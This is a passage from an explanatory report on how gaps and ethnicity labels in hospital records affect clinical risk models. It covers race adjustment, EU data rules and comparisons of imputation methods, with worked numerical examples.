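1. In group A, the 8,000 patients without a recorded history really have none, and 80 of them (1%) get cancer.
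2. In group B, 9,000 patients have no recorded history. They include 1,000 with an affected relative, so 130 of them (1.44%) get cancer.
3. A model that does not know the group learns one average risk for all 17,000 patients without a recorded history, which is 210 / 17,000 = 1.24%.
4. This is too high for group A and too low for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded family histories | 2,000 | 1,000 |
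| True risk with no recorded history | 1% | 1.44% |
| Predicted risk with no recorded history | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| Cancers predicted in the whole group | 199 | 161 |
| Cancers that occur | 180 | 180 |

The model's total is correct, so a test on all 20,000 patients together would show good calibration. If the model also had each patient's group as an input, it would predict 1% and 1.44%, and both group totals would be correct.

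Missing family histories explain only part of the race term's effect in the real study. If Black participants had the same true rate of family history as white participants, 8.4%, the survey would have missed a family history in 2.5% of them, or about one in 38 of those with no reported history. If those people had 1.8 times the usual odds of cancer, they would raise the average odds among Black participants with no reported history by about 2%, whereas the model raised them by 38%. Zink and colleagues also attribute the higher odds to other factors, including unequal screening, access to care and environment.

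Missing histories also cannot explain why a reported history did not predict risk among Black participants. In the example, the 1,000 patients in group B whose history was recorded still have a 5% risk. Some survey answers may have been wrong, for instance if people knew that a parent had had cancer but not which kind. Chance may also have contributed, since the race-adjusted model gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.34 for the odds ratio among Black participants. The pattern persisted when the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance and when they coded family history in other ways. The study is good evidence that family history was a less useful predictor for Black participants, but weaker evidence that underreporting was the main reason.

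### The dispute over race as an input

Supporters of race adjustment argue that leaving race out does not make a model neutral. Emma Pierson, one of the researchers, said that leaving it out tells the algorithm to "pretend that family history is equally useful for everyone", according to Technion Canada's *Considering Race In Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities*. If Black patients' records are less complete, a race-blind model will underestimate their risk, and fewer of them may be offered screening that could save their lives. These patients need a decision before better records are available, which may take years.

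A second study supports this position. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used data from 4,230 patients to compare four models that predict whether bowel cancer will return after surgery. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and made the models fairer by several measures.

Critics can point to the harm that earlier race adjustments did. Doctors use an equation called eGFR to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Its developers found that it underestimated kidney function in Black patients, so they added a race term. As *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) describes, fewer Black patients were then diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, referred to a specialist or assessed for a transplant. Race was partly a proxy for social conditions, but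 a race term in a medical formula can look like a biological fact. Medicine has also reconsidered race-specific equations for lung function, the subject of *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026).

Critics also argue that hospitals should improve how they record family history. El Mir and colleagues object that statistical corrections come after data collection and so leave the causes of the gaps in place. In the example, a race-adjusted model gives a risk of 1.44% to all 9,000 patients in group B without a recorded history, including the 1,000 who have an affected relative and a true risk of 5%. If the hospital offers early screening above 3%, these 1,000 patients will miss it under either model, but a doctor who asks about their relatives will identify them.

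A race term can also become outdated when records improve, as in the earlier stroke example. If staff start recording every family history in group B, the adjusted model still predicts a 1.44% risk for the 8,000 patients without a family history. It predicts 216 cancers in group B instead of 180 until the developers retrain it.

The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Zink and colleagues also want better data, and they warn that race adjustment can fail if the outcome is biased. If doctors miss more cancers in Black patients, for example, a model may underestimate their risk. Race terms can also affect access to care differently. The kidney term made Black patients appear healthier and reduced their access to treatment, whereas the bowel cancer term would make more of them eligible for screening. A hospital can check for this effect before it adopts a model, and can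 use a race term temporarily while it improves its records, but the model needs each patient's race as an input.

### Missing and wrong ethnicity labels

US hospitals often have no record of a patient's race or ethnicity. In *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) combine earlier measurements with their experience of CHoRUS, which pools records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several hospital sites. In one New York City health system, 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on file. Among patients who recorded their own race or ethnicity, 66.5% chose categories that differed from their record.

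Errors in recorded race are more common for some groups. When researchers compared the records of patients who had stayed at two different hospitals, the recorded race usually matched for white and Black patients but often differed for patients in all other categories. One reason is that some clerks feel uncomfortable asking, so they guess from a patient's name or appearance. In one study, 28% of patients did not want to give this information to a clerk.

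Hospitals also use different categories. All the CHoRUS sites followed the US government's two options for ethnicity, Hispanic or not Hispanic, but some offered more than 100 subcategories. Some had a "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick several boxes. The same person could therefore appear under different labels at two sites, and developers who merge the data have to decide which labels match. The government revised its standards in 2024 and describes the categories as social and political, with no biological definition.

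Gaps are common in other large datasets. About one in five people on Medicaid have no recorded race or ethnicity, according to *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*. When researchers linked Medicaid records to census data to fill these gaps, the estimated death rates of racial and ethnic groups changed. In England, 81.7% of patients in CPRD's linked GP and hospital data had an ethnicity code in 2023, according to *Exploring spillover effects following surgical de-implementation*.

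Tsalidis and colleagues recommend that hospitals explain why they ask about race and ethnicity, train staff to ask, and let patients choose their own categories. They also want developers to disclose the quality of the race and ethnicity data behind their models. They call whether to use race as a model input a complex decision and take no position on it. Developers can also use race and ethnicity labels to compare a trained model's errors between groups.

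### Why missing labels hide a model's errors

To check whether a model works equally well across ethnic groups, an analyst calculates its AUROC, calibration or detection rate separately for each group. This comparison excludes patients with no recorded ethnicity, and the model may work worst for them.

Suppose 1,000 patients from a minority group develop sepsis. The hospital has recorded the ethnicity of 600, mostly regular patients with full records, and the model detects sepsis in 480 of them. It detects sepsis in only 200 of the other 400, whose records are sparse. A check based only on patients with recorded ethnicity would give a detection rate of 80% for this group, but the true rate is 68%. If the hospital has recorded no one's ethnicity, it can calculate only an overall detection rate, which a poor result for a small group barely changes.

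Wrong ethnicity labels usually make groups look more alike. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in white patients and 70% in Asian patients, a true gap of 20 points. If a quarter of the patients labelled Asian are really white, the measured rate for that label is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 90% = 75%, and the gap appears to be 15 points.

Analysts sometimes estimate a patient's missing ethnicity from their surname and neighbourhood. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that such estimates can distort the measured differences between groups and lead hospitals to poor decisions about a model. The estimates are least useful where people of different backgrounds share surnames and live in the same areas.

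### EU privacy law and checks for bias

European Union law also limits who may use ethnicity labels. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, as *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* explains. These categories include health data and racial or ethnic origin. A hospital can rely on an exception to treat its patients, but that exception does not automatically allow a software company to use their ethnicity data to test a model.

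The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. *Balancing Bias Mitigation and Data Protection in AI-Driven Healthcare* (Doğan, 2025) describes an "identification paradox" in the conflict between this law and data protection law. Developers need details about patients to detect bias, but each added detail makes the patients easier to identify. Doğan cites research suggesting that 15 demographic attributes are enough to single out 99.98% of Americans.

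The AI Act originally had a narrow exception for this purpose, Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analyses. It covered only the developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, may now also process ethnicity data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

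1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
2. They limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including codes in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. They delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
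6. They record why they needed the data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition could be awkward in healthcare, where the hospital usually has the labels and a company has the model. Under Article 4a, the hospital could run the check itself but could not send the labels to the company. The fifth condition makes repeated checks harder, because an organisation must delete its data and collect it again unless it has another legal reason to keep it. The exception also doesn't help a hospital that has never asked patients about their ethnicity, because it has no data to analyse.

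Article 4a also does not require hospitals to check for bias. Developers of high-risk systems have that duty, but the 2026 regulation postponed it to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Mondaq reports that Parliament and the Council both backed 2 August 2028 during the negotiations as the start date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

In September 2026, the German TÜV association, which represents testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of medical device law could take such devices out of the AI Act. Only a few of the act's articles apply to certain other regulated products, and Article 4a is not one of them. If the reform put medical devices in that group, their developers would lose the Article 4a exception.

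The GDPR's prohibition is still in force. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed its position on a wider reform of EU digital rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still has to negotiate with Parliament.

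The European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records to be phased in by 2031, could give researchers more data. But it will supply anonymised data by default, and Doğan warns that anonymisation can remove the details needed to check for bias. Researchers can get coded records of individual patients if they show that anonymised data would not be enough. Patients can also opt out, which could create gaps like those in England.

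### Measuring the effect of unequal gaps

Researchers who have the labels can delete data on purpose and measure the effect on each group. Getzen, Ungar and colleagues did this with MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care dataset, in *Mining for Equitable Health* (2022; journal version January 2023). They simulated the gaps that unequal access to care leaves in records and measured how well models still predicted disease. The models lost more accuracy for groups that tend to have less access to care or to seek it less often.

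The loss was also larger when the gaps were realistic than when the researchers deleted entries at random. Related entries tend to go missing together. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of diabetes and insulin, where real records usually contain both or neither. Suppose 30% of patients with diabetes lack the diagnosis and 30% lack the insulin prescription. If the gaps are independent, only 9% lack both, and the model can recognise the other 91% from at least one entry. If the gaps always occur together, 30% lack both. Tests that delete values independently can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

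Newer work suggests that common ways of handling missing data do not remove such differences. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, a thesis from the same university, examined a model that identifies patients who may need palliative care. None of the methods it tested eliminated the existing disparities between Black and white patients. The disparities were largest with missing indicators, which would have directed more palliative care to white patients. The result comes from one site. A plausible explanation is that a blank may mean good health in one group and poor access to care in another, while a simple missing indicator gives it the same weight in both.

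The thesis also found that reducing the gaps in patients' lists of diagnoses improved a triage model for both groups, but more for white patients. Better recording can therefore improve predictions for every group and still widen the difference between them, so a hospital that improves its records also needs ethnicity labels to see who benefits.

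## Comparing ways to fill gaps in hospital risk scores

Hospitals need a way to calculate a risk score when a value is missing and nobody can retrieve it in time. Researchers have compared many methods and disagree about which works best. Much of the disagreement arises because some studied gaps that occurred in real care, while others created gaps by deleting values.

### Nine ways to handle one blank

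Suppose a hospital wants to use today's lactate, in millimoles per litre, to predict which patients will deteriorate. Patient D has no result today:

| Patient | Heart rate | Lactate yesterday | Lactate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 120 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| D | 110 | 1.6 | blank |

Deletion removes patient D from the development data. It is the default in most statistical software, according to *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, and it can bias results unless the gaps are completely random. It also leaves the hospital without a score for patients like D. PREDICT v3, a breast cancer survival calculator, has this problem because it requires some inputs. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, it could not estimate survival for about a quarter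 of the patients in one dataset.

Mean filling gives D the average of the recorded results, (1.0 + 2.4 + 2.6) / 3 = 2.0. Normal-value filling uses the middle of the normal range, so with a range of 0.5 to 2.2, D gets 1.35. Normal-value filling makes sense if doctors skip the test when they expect a normal result.

Carrying the last observation forward gives D yesterday's value of 1.6, which assumes the value has not changed since. This method cannot fill the gap for a patient who has never had the test.

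Regression imputation estimates the value from the patient's other data. The straight line that best fits patients A, B and C is:

lactate = 0.04 × heart rate − 2.0

D's heart rate of 110 gives an estimated lactate of 2.4. The method assumes that untested patients have the same average lactate as tested patients with the same heart rate, so the lactate values must be missing at random (MAR). If several columns have gaps, the software first fills them all with rough guesses. It then re-estimates the missing values in each column from the other columns and repeats the cycle several times, a procedure called chained equations.

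Multiple imputation accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. The measured results of A, B and C differ from the line by −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2. Adding these differences to D's 2.4 gives three plausible values: 2.2, 2.8 and 2.2. (Real software also varies the line.) Suppose the risk score is 10% for a lactate up to 2.5 and 20% above that. The three values give risks of 10%, 20% and 10%, which average 13.3%. Averaging the three lactates first would give 2.4 and a risk of 10%, which ignores the chance that D's lactate is above 2.5.

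A variant called predictive mean matching copies a recorded result from a patient with a similar predicted value. The line predicts 2.0 for B and 2.8 for C, which are equally close to the 2.4 it predicts for D, so D gets either B's actual result of 2.4 or C's actual result of 2.6. The filled value therefore always falls within the range of recorded results.

Random-forest imputation uses decision trees instead of the line. One tree might split patients by whether their heart rate is above 90, which groups D with B and C. The tree then fills D's missing value with the average of B and C, 2.5. The software averages the results of many such trees, each built from a different random sample of patients. Trees can capture curved relationships and combinations of inputs that a straight line misses.

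A missing indicator is an extra column that is 1 for D and 0 for everyone else. The analyst still fills in D's lactate with a value such as 2.0. In a weighted formula, D's lactate contributes b × 2.0 + c to the score, where b is the weight for lactate and c is the weight for a missing result. The filled value hardly matters here, because if the analyst used 1.35 instead, training would raise c by 0.65 × b and D's score would stay the same.

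Gradient-boosted trees can use missing values directly. The algorithm builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose that in a large development dataset, 5% of patients with a lactate up to 2.2 deteriorate, compared with 20% of those above 2.2 and 6% of those without a result. When a tree splits patients at 2.2, the algorithm tests the patients without a result on each side and groups them with the low results, because their rate of deterioration is closer to that group's.

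| Method | D's lactate | Main assumption | Immediate score for a new patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | none | Gaps are completely random | No |
| Mean | 2.0 | Missing results have the same average as recorded ones | Yes |
| Normal value | 1.35 | Staff skip tests they expect to be normal | Yes |
| Last observation | 1.6 | The value has not changed | Yes, if there is an earlier result |
| Regression | 2.4 | MAR | Yes, with a stored formula |
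| Multiple imputation | 2.2, 2.8, 2.2 | MAR | Often too slow |
| Random forest | 2.5 | MAR | Only if the software can store the trees |
| Missing indicator | 2.0, marked missing | Blanks keep the same meaning | Yes |
| Boosted trees | blank | Blanks keep the same meaning | Yes |

The obstacles to real-time use are mostly practical. Digitale and colleagues explain that most imputation software cannot save a model fitted to the development data and apply it to a new patient. One workaround is to add the new patient to the development data and run the imputation again, but this takes too long with large datasets, and privacy rules may keep those data out of the live system. Even the widely used package *mice*, which can fill gaps for a single new patient, partly refits its models each time.

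### Catheter infections in Leuven

A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs or fluids, but bacteria can enter the blood through it and cause an infection. Shan Gao, Elena Albu and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, compared ways of handling missing data in a model that predicts these infections. Their preprint, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, appeared in 2025, and a journal published the study in April 2026.

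The abstract of the journal version, in IVTeam's *Dynamic risk prediction of central-line associated bloodstream infection*, describes data on 30,862 catheter episodes at University Hospitals Leuven in 2012 and 2013. The model predicted the risk of infection over the next seven days, and the researchers tested it daily up to 14 days after doctors placed the catheter. For each of these days, called landmarks, the model used the patients still at risk and the data available by then. The researchers combined all the landmarks in one model.

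The model also had to allow for patients who died or went home before they could develop an infection in hospital. In a simplified version with whole days, the calculation is:

seven-day risk = sum over days 1 to 7 of (chance of still being at risk when the day starts × chance of infection that day)

Suppose that each day a patient has a 0.2% chance of infection and a 15% chance of dying or going home. The probability of still being at risk is multiplied by 0.848 each day, so the seven-day risk of infection is 0.9%. A model that ignored deaths and discharges would predict 1.4%.

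The team tested filling gaps with the median or most common value, with the last observation, and with estimates from multiple imputation, random forests or mixed-effects models. Mixed-effects models estimate a missing value from the patient's own earlier results and the pattern in all patients. The team also tested missing indicators, alone and combined with the other methods. They judged the predictions by AUROC, calibration and the scaled Brier score, which is 0 for a model that gives everyone the average risk and 1 for perfect predictions.

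The methods performed similarly on all three measures. Missing indicators had the highest average AUROC, 0.782. Mixed-effects models combined with indicators had the highest AUROC on any single day, 0.783 on day 4. Random forests combined with indicators had the best scaled Brier scores on earlier days.

Missing indicators, though simple, performed slightly better than the elaborate methods, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. Gao and colleagues conclude that whether a value was recorded may itself help to predict risk, which fits the evidence on test timing in Boston.

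They also warn that missing indicators may work less well elsewhere or later, because recording patterns change, as they did with the hospital's ciclosporin tests. The comparison used patients from just two years, so it could not show how much worse the indicators would perform after such a change.

### Values deleted from children's records

Digitale and colleagues needed data with known values to measure how close each method came to them. They used the records of 886 children on ventilators in San Francisco, who had 1,220 intubations (insertions of a breathing tube). The share of four-hour windows without a value ranged from zero for age and sex to 77% for white blood cell counts.

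The researchers first made a complete dataset by filling every gap. They drew a straight line between the values before and after each gap, or copied the nearest value if there was one on only one side. For measurements that a child had never had, they used standard formulas or random forests. They then deleted values in five ways:

- completely at random
- depending only on values that stayed in the data
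- depending mostly on values that stayed, and partly on the deleted ones
- depending equally on both
- depending only on the deleted values

In the last three, data are missing not at random (MNAR), to an increasing degree. For each of the five, the researchers deleted about 10%, 18% or 36% of the data and repeated each deletion 20 times, which gave 300 datasets per predicted outcome.

One outcome was whether staff would remove the breathing tube without having to put it back within 48 hours. The model predicted this 12 hours ahead, before clinicians were likely to have decided whether to remove it. The other outcome was blood pressure four hours later. The main prediction model used boosted trees. The researchers trained everything on the earlier three quarters of the intubations and tested it on the rest. They did not use the outcome for imputation.

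Carrying the last observation forward came closest to the deleted values. The table shows how much each method reduced the average squared error compared with mean filling. The units are squared standard deviations, so mean filling would have an error of about 1 if gaps were random:

| Method | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Last observation carried forward | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 0.33 |
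| LASSO, a regression that drops weak inputs | 0.26 |
| Bayesian regression with predictive mean matching | 0.22 |

Filling gaps with the last observation also generally gave the best predictions, but by a smaller margin, averaging a 1.28% improvement over other methods across the outcomes and models. For successful tube removal, multiple imputation with random forests had the highest AUROC when 10% or 18% of the data were missing, and the last observation had the highest at 36%. Boosted trees that accepted missing values did almost as well as the last observation on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct predictions among children with the outcome and the share among those without it. Both methods need very little computing.

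Filling gaps with the mean recovered the missing values least accurately but still worked fairly well with boosted trees. Digitale and colleagues suggest that this is because the trees can split on the repeated average. If hundreds of patients have a lactate of exactly 2.0, a tree can separate them from other patients, so the filled value works like a missing indicator. Mean filling did worse with LASSO, which cannot isolate a single value in this way.

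The amount of missing data affected predictions more than the reason it was missing did. This is surprising, because most imputation methods are valid only if gaps are random or depend on recorded values. The explanation is probably that measurements were frequent. If a high heart rate is deleted because it is high, the reading from four hours earlier was usually high too, so any method that uses the earlier reading can estimate the missing one reasonably well.

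The researchers built the complete dataset by interpolating between measurements, which may have favoured carrying the last observation forward. For example, if staff measured a lactate of 1.6 at 8:00 and 2.0 at 16:00, the researchers would have filled in 1.8 at noon. If they later deleted that value, carrying 1.6 forward would miss it by only 0.2, although the child's real lactate at noon might have been 3.0. To check for this bias, they looked separately at the errors on values that staff had recorded. Those errors were larger, but carrying the last observation forward and random forests still did best.

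### Tests that doctors order only on suspicion

In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared methods of handling gaps that arose in real care at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Their model predicted whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 12 hours. Of the 105,198 patients in the data, 4.7% died or moved to intensive care during their first week.

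The model used age, sex, race and 12 laboratory tests. In any 12-hour period, five routine tests were missing for about half of patients and seven others, including lactate, for about 90%. Whether a patient had one of these less common tests was a strong predictor of deterioration. Staff measured the oxygen pressure in the blood of 71% of patients who deteriorated but only 16% of the others. These percentages imply that about 18% of patients who had the test deteriorated, compared with under 2% of those who never had it. Doctors may have ordered some of these tests when a patient was already getting worse.

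Predictive mean matching performed worst in all three types of model the researchers tried. It fills in an untested patient's missing result with one from a similar tested patient, but doctors had tested that patient because they were worried. The method therefore gives many apparently healthy people the results of sicker ones, and it removes the evidence that nobody thought these people needed the test.

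In the two models that looked at one 12-hour period at a time, the best approach was to carry the last result forward and use a normal value for patients without one. This follows the way doctors order tests. The ranking changed for an LSTM, a neural network that reads a patient's periods in order. There, two methods that keep blanks distinct did best. One sorts each test into "low", "normal", "high" or "unknown". The other, called a missingness embedding, gives the network a pair of learned numbers for each test:

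- if the result is missing: the pair (u₁, u₂)
- if the result is x: the pair (x × v₁, x × v₂)

Training determines u and v along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to choose a fill-in value or define what is normal.

Carrying results forward made the LSTM significantly worse when combined with the four categories, probably because the network could no longer tell a new result from an old one. If a patient had a high lactate on Monday and no test since, the filled record shows a high lactate every day, although the doctors may have stopped testing because the patient had recovered.

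### Missing notes and missing measurements

Bhandari and Tyagi (2026) studied what happens when a model loses a whole type of data, such as all clinical notes. According to *Learning from Missing EHR Data*, a summary of their study, they tested models on three hospital datasets, including MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV from Boston. They hid increasing amounts of numerical data and compared neural networks that accept missing values with an approach that fills them in first.

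The networks that accept blanks were generally more stable, especially when many values were missing. Imputation only sometimes did as well. Predictions worsened most when whether a value was missing depended on the value itself, unlike in the San Francisco study.

In a separate test, the researchers hid either the notes or the measurements, and losing the notes usually hurt predictions more. Notes can contain a doctor's summary of the illness and its course, which a model cannot easily reconstruct from numbers, whereas a missing heart rate often has close substitutes among the other measurements. A hospital that plans to use both types of data should therefore test how its model performs when notes, as well as single measurements, are late or missing.

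*Mind the Gaps*, apparently an earlier version of the study, objects to imputation because it can change the distribution of the data. Mean filling does change it, since filling half of a column with its average halves the column's variance. But the objection is weaker for prediction than for research that describes patients. At Duke, filling gaps with normal values gave a large share of patients exactly the same result, which badly distorted the distribution, but it still contributed to the best predictions in the simpler models.

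### Why the rankings differ

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no clearly best method in a broader study, *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*. They tested eight methods on intensive care, breast cancer and COVID-19 data after deleting between 10% and 90% of values. Chained equations and random forests estimated the deleted values most accurately. But predictions based on those estimates did not have significantly different AUROCs from predictions based on simple median filling. GAIN, a neural network that generates missing values, gave the least accurate estimates, but predictions based on them were sometimes competitive.

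| Study | Patients | Gaps | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Hospital patients with central lines | Real | All similar, missing indicators slightly ahead |
| Digitale and colleagues | Children on ventilators | Artificial | Last observation, random forests in some tests |
| Sun and colleagues | Adults on general wards | Real | Last observation with normal values, or methods that keep blanks distinct |
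| Bhandari and Tyagi | Mostly intensive care | Artificial | Networks that accept blanks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three different groups | Artificial | No clear winner |

How often staff measure a value explains part of the disagreement. In San Francisco, carrying the last observation forward filled gaps more accurately for measurements that were more stable from one window to the next (the correlation between stability and error was −0.92). At Duke, more than 80% of patients never had their blood oxygen pressure measured during the study period, so they had no observation to carry forward, and this method could work there only in combination with another.

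The effect of the gap-filling method also depends on the outcome being predicted. A child's blood pressure in four hours depends heavily on the current reading, and the San Francisco models predicted it about equally well whichever method filled the gaps. Results varied more between methods for tube removal, but the comparison is rough because the two outcomes used different measures of accuracy. For deterioration and infection, a missing test result can itself be evidence, because doctors order tests when they suspect these conditions.

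How much a missing value helps prediction probably also depends on the model's other inputs. Apart from laboratory tests, the Duke model used only age, sex and race, so whether a test was ordered was its main indication of how ill the staff thought a patient was. The Leuven model may have had other inputs that carried the same information, which would explain why indicators for missing values added so little.

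Missing indicators helped more with real gaps than with artificial ones. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) reports that they improved predictions from hospital records with naturally occurring gaps. They helped only slightly and inconsistently in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where a computer had deleted the values. Digitale and colleagues left out missing indicators because changes in clinical practice can make them unreliable.

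Some disagreements come from details of the deletion procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions worsened fastest when gaps were completely random, while Bhandari and Tyagi found the opposite. To create the completely random gaps, Zhang's team deleted values from every variable, but for the other two kinds of gap they deleted values from only half of the variables. At the same stated rate, the random deletions may therefore have removed about twice as much data.

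The results for models that accept missing values are also hard to interpret. Imputation followed by a random forest usually beat XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that took the missing values directly. But the two approaches differ in their prediction model as well as in how they handle gaps, so the random forest might have done better on these data even if no values were missing.

*Comparing Imputation Methods for Clinical Prediction Model Development under Complex Missingness Scenarios* (2026) found that k-nearest neighbours, which fills a gap with the average result from the most similar patients, performed most consistently. With two neighbours chosen by heart rate, patient D would get 2.5, the average of B and C. K-nearest neighbours was also the fastest method in that study, but the best choice may depend on which variables have gaps. These comparisons are more useful to a hospital as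 a list of methods to try on its own data than as a ranking.

### How artificial gaps differ from real ones

Researchers delete known values so that they can compare each filled value with the original. With real gaps, as in Leuven and Durham, they can check the final predictions but cannot know how wrong the filled values were. Most experiments use the simplest kinds of deletion. In *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 46 studies of methods for missing health data. In 29 of them, researchers simulated completely random gaps, which are the least realistic kind for tests that doctors choose to order.

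Gaps that depend on the missing value may not be realistic either. Zhang and colleagues used a standard formula to make some values more likely to disappear than others. They acknowledge that this may not resemble how a doctor decides whether to order a test. A doctor considers the patient's appearance, previous results and the time of day, and may skip several related tests at once.

Real gaps also tend to last longer than artificial ones. If an experimenter independently deletes 18% of a child's four-hourly values, the value before a deleted one is still there 82% of the time. But if a laboratory measures white blood cells once a day, five four-hour windows in a row are empty, and the last result can be 20 hours old. The San Francisco team filled such long gaps before the experiment began, so their results probably made carrying values forward look safer than it is for infrequent laboratory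 tests.

A hospital could get better evidence by measuring some of the values that are actually missing. For example, its laboratory could measure creatinine in leftover blood from a random sample of patients for whom nobody had ordered the test. Comparing these results with the filled values would show how large the errors are in patients whom doctors chose not to test. Even a few hundred samples could show whether untested patients on a given ward usually have normal creatinine.

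### Large errors behind a good average

A small average error can hide dangerous errors for a few patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have no lactate result. The true value is 1.3 for 950 of them and 5.0 for the other 50. Filling every gap with 1.35 gives an average error of 0.23, but the error is 0.05 for the 950 healthy patients and 3.65 for the 50 sick ones, whom the score is supposed to find. The score's AUROC could still be high if most of the patients who deteriorate have recorded results.

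Zhang and colleagues found in experiments that predictions worsened much more when values were missing from the most informative inputs, even if the average error over all inputs was moderate. Researchers who report one error figure for 100 variables can miss a serious error in the two or three that largely determine the score.

The choice of method can also determine whether a particular patient sees a doctor. If a ward sends a doctor to everyone with a lactate above 2.2, patient D gets a visit when the missing value is estimated by regression or random forest, but not when it is filled with the mean, a normal value or yesterday's result. Using two methods with the same AUROC could therefore lead to visits for different patients. A hospital can run both methods on its stored records, count how many patients cross the threshold with only one of them, and have clinicians review those cases.

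Doctors also need to know which numbers are estimates. Digitale and colleagues point out that an average from other patients means little for an individual patient. The patient's own result from the day before is easier to interpret, because a doctor can see its date and decide whether to repeat the test.

Developers can also make a model less dependent on values that are often missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) presents training methods for decision trees and weighted formulas that balance accuracy against the number of missing inputs a prediction needs. If heart rate predicts deterioration almost as well as lactate, such a tree would use heart rate first and might never need the lactate of a patient like D. This works only when a commonly recorded input can replace the missing one. If a patient has a normal heart rate but dangerously high lactate, the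 only safe option is to measure lactate.

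## When gaps are handled differently in development and in use

Developers often fill gaps one way when they build a model and another way when doctors use it. In *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that the developers of QRISK3, the successor to the QRISK2 heart-risk formula, used multiple imputation, but the calculator replaces a patient's missing value with an average for people of the same age and sex. A test that uses multiple imputation may not show how accurate the scores are when the calculator fills gaps with these averages.

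### The Manchester simulation

In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) investigated which combinations of methods are safe. For each combination, they asked whether the development method produces a model that works about as well in use as the true formula would, and whether the test accurately estimates how the model will perform in use. Both answers depend on whether the software accepts missing values or requires every value before it gives a score.

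The researchers simulated 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for testing. Each patient had two inputs, and 20% of patients had the outcome. One input was always recorded. The other was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, for one of five reasons:

- pure chance
- the value of the recorded input
- the recorded input and the missing value itself
- the recorded input and the outcome
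- all three

Gaps that depend on the recorded input and the outcome are missing at random (MAR) during development, because the developers know the outcome. The same gaps are missing not at random (MNAR) when the model is in use, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

The reason for the gaps could differ between development and testing. Combining this with the other settings gave 600 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one 100 times. They compared dropping patients with incomplete data, mean filling, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern submodels, which use a separate model for each combination of recorded inputs.

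### Why imputation uses the outcome

During development, multiple imputation normally uses the outcome to help estimate missing inputs, even though the outcome is what the model is meant to predict. Leaving it out weakens the relationship between inputs and outcome that the model is supposed to learn.

Suppose a model predicts deterioration using only whether lactate is high. A hospital has records of 200 patients and measured lactate in a random 100 of them. Of these 100, 20 deteriorated, and 15 of those 20 had high lactate. Of the 80 who did not, 20 had high lactate. The true risk is therefore 15 / 35 = 43% with high lactate and 5 / 65 = 8% without. The other 100 patients are the same, except that nobody measured their lactate.

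If the software ignores the outcome, it assigns a high lactate value to a random 35 of the 100 unmeasured patients, of whom about 7 deteriorated. In the filled data, the risk of deterioration is 22 / 70 = 31% with high lactate and 18 / 130 = 14% without, so the model underestimates the effect of high lactate. If the software uses the outcome, it assigns a high value to 15 of the 20 unmeasured patients who deteriorated and to 20 of the other 80. The model then learns the correct risks of 43% and 8%.

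The same procedure makes the model score better in a test than it does in use. When the software has used the outcome to fill the gaps, the AUROC for all 200 patients is 0.75. On the ward, nobody knows who will deteriorate, so the model can only give the 100 patients without a lactate result the average risk of 20%, and its AUROC falls to 0.69.

The higher figure, 0.75, would be correct for a ward that measured everyone's lactate, but not for one that leaves half the results blank. In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) call performance with complete data "ideal" and performance with missing values "pragmatic".

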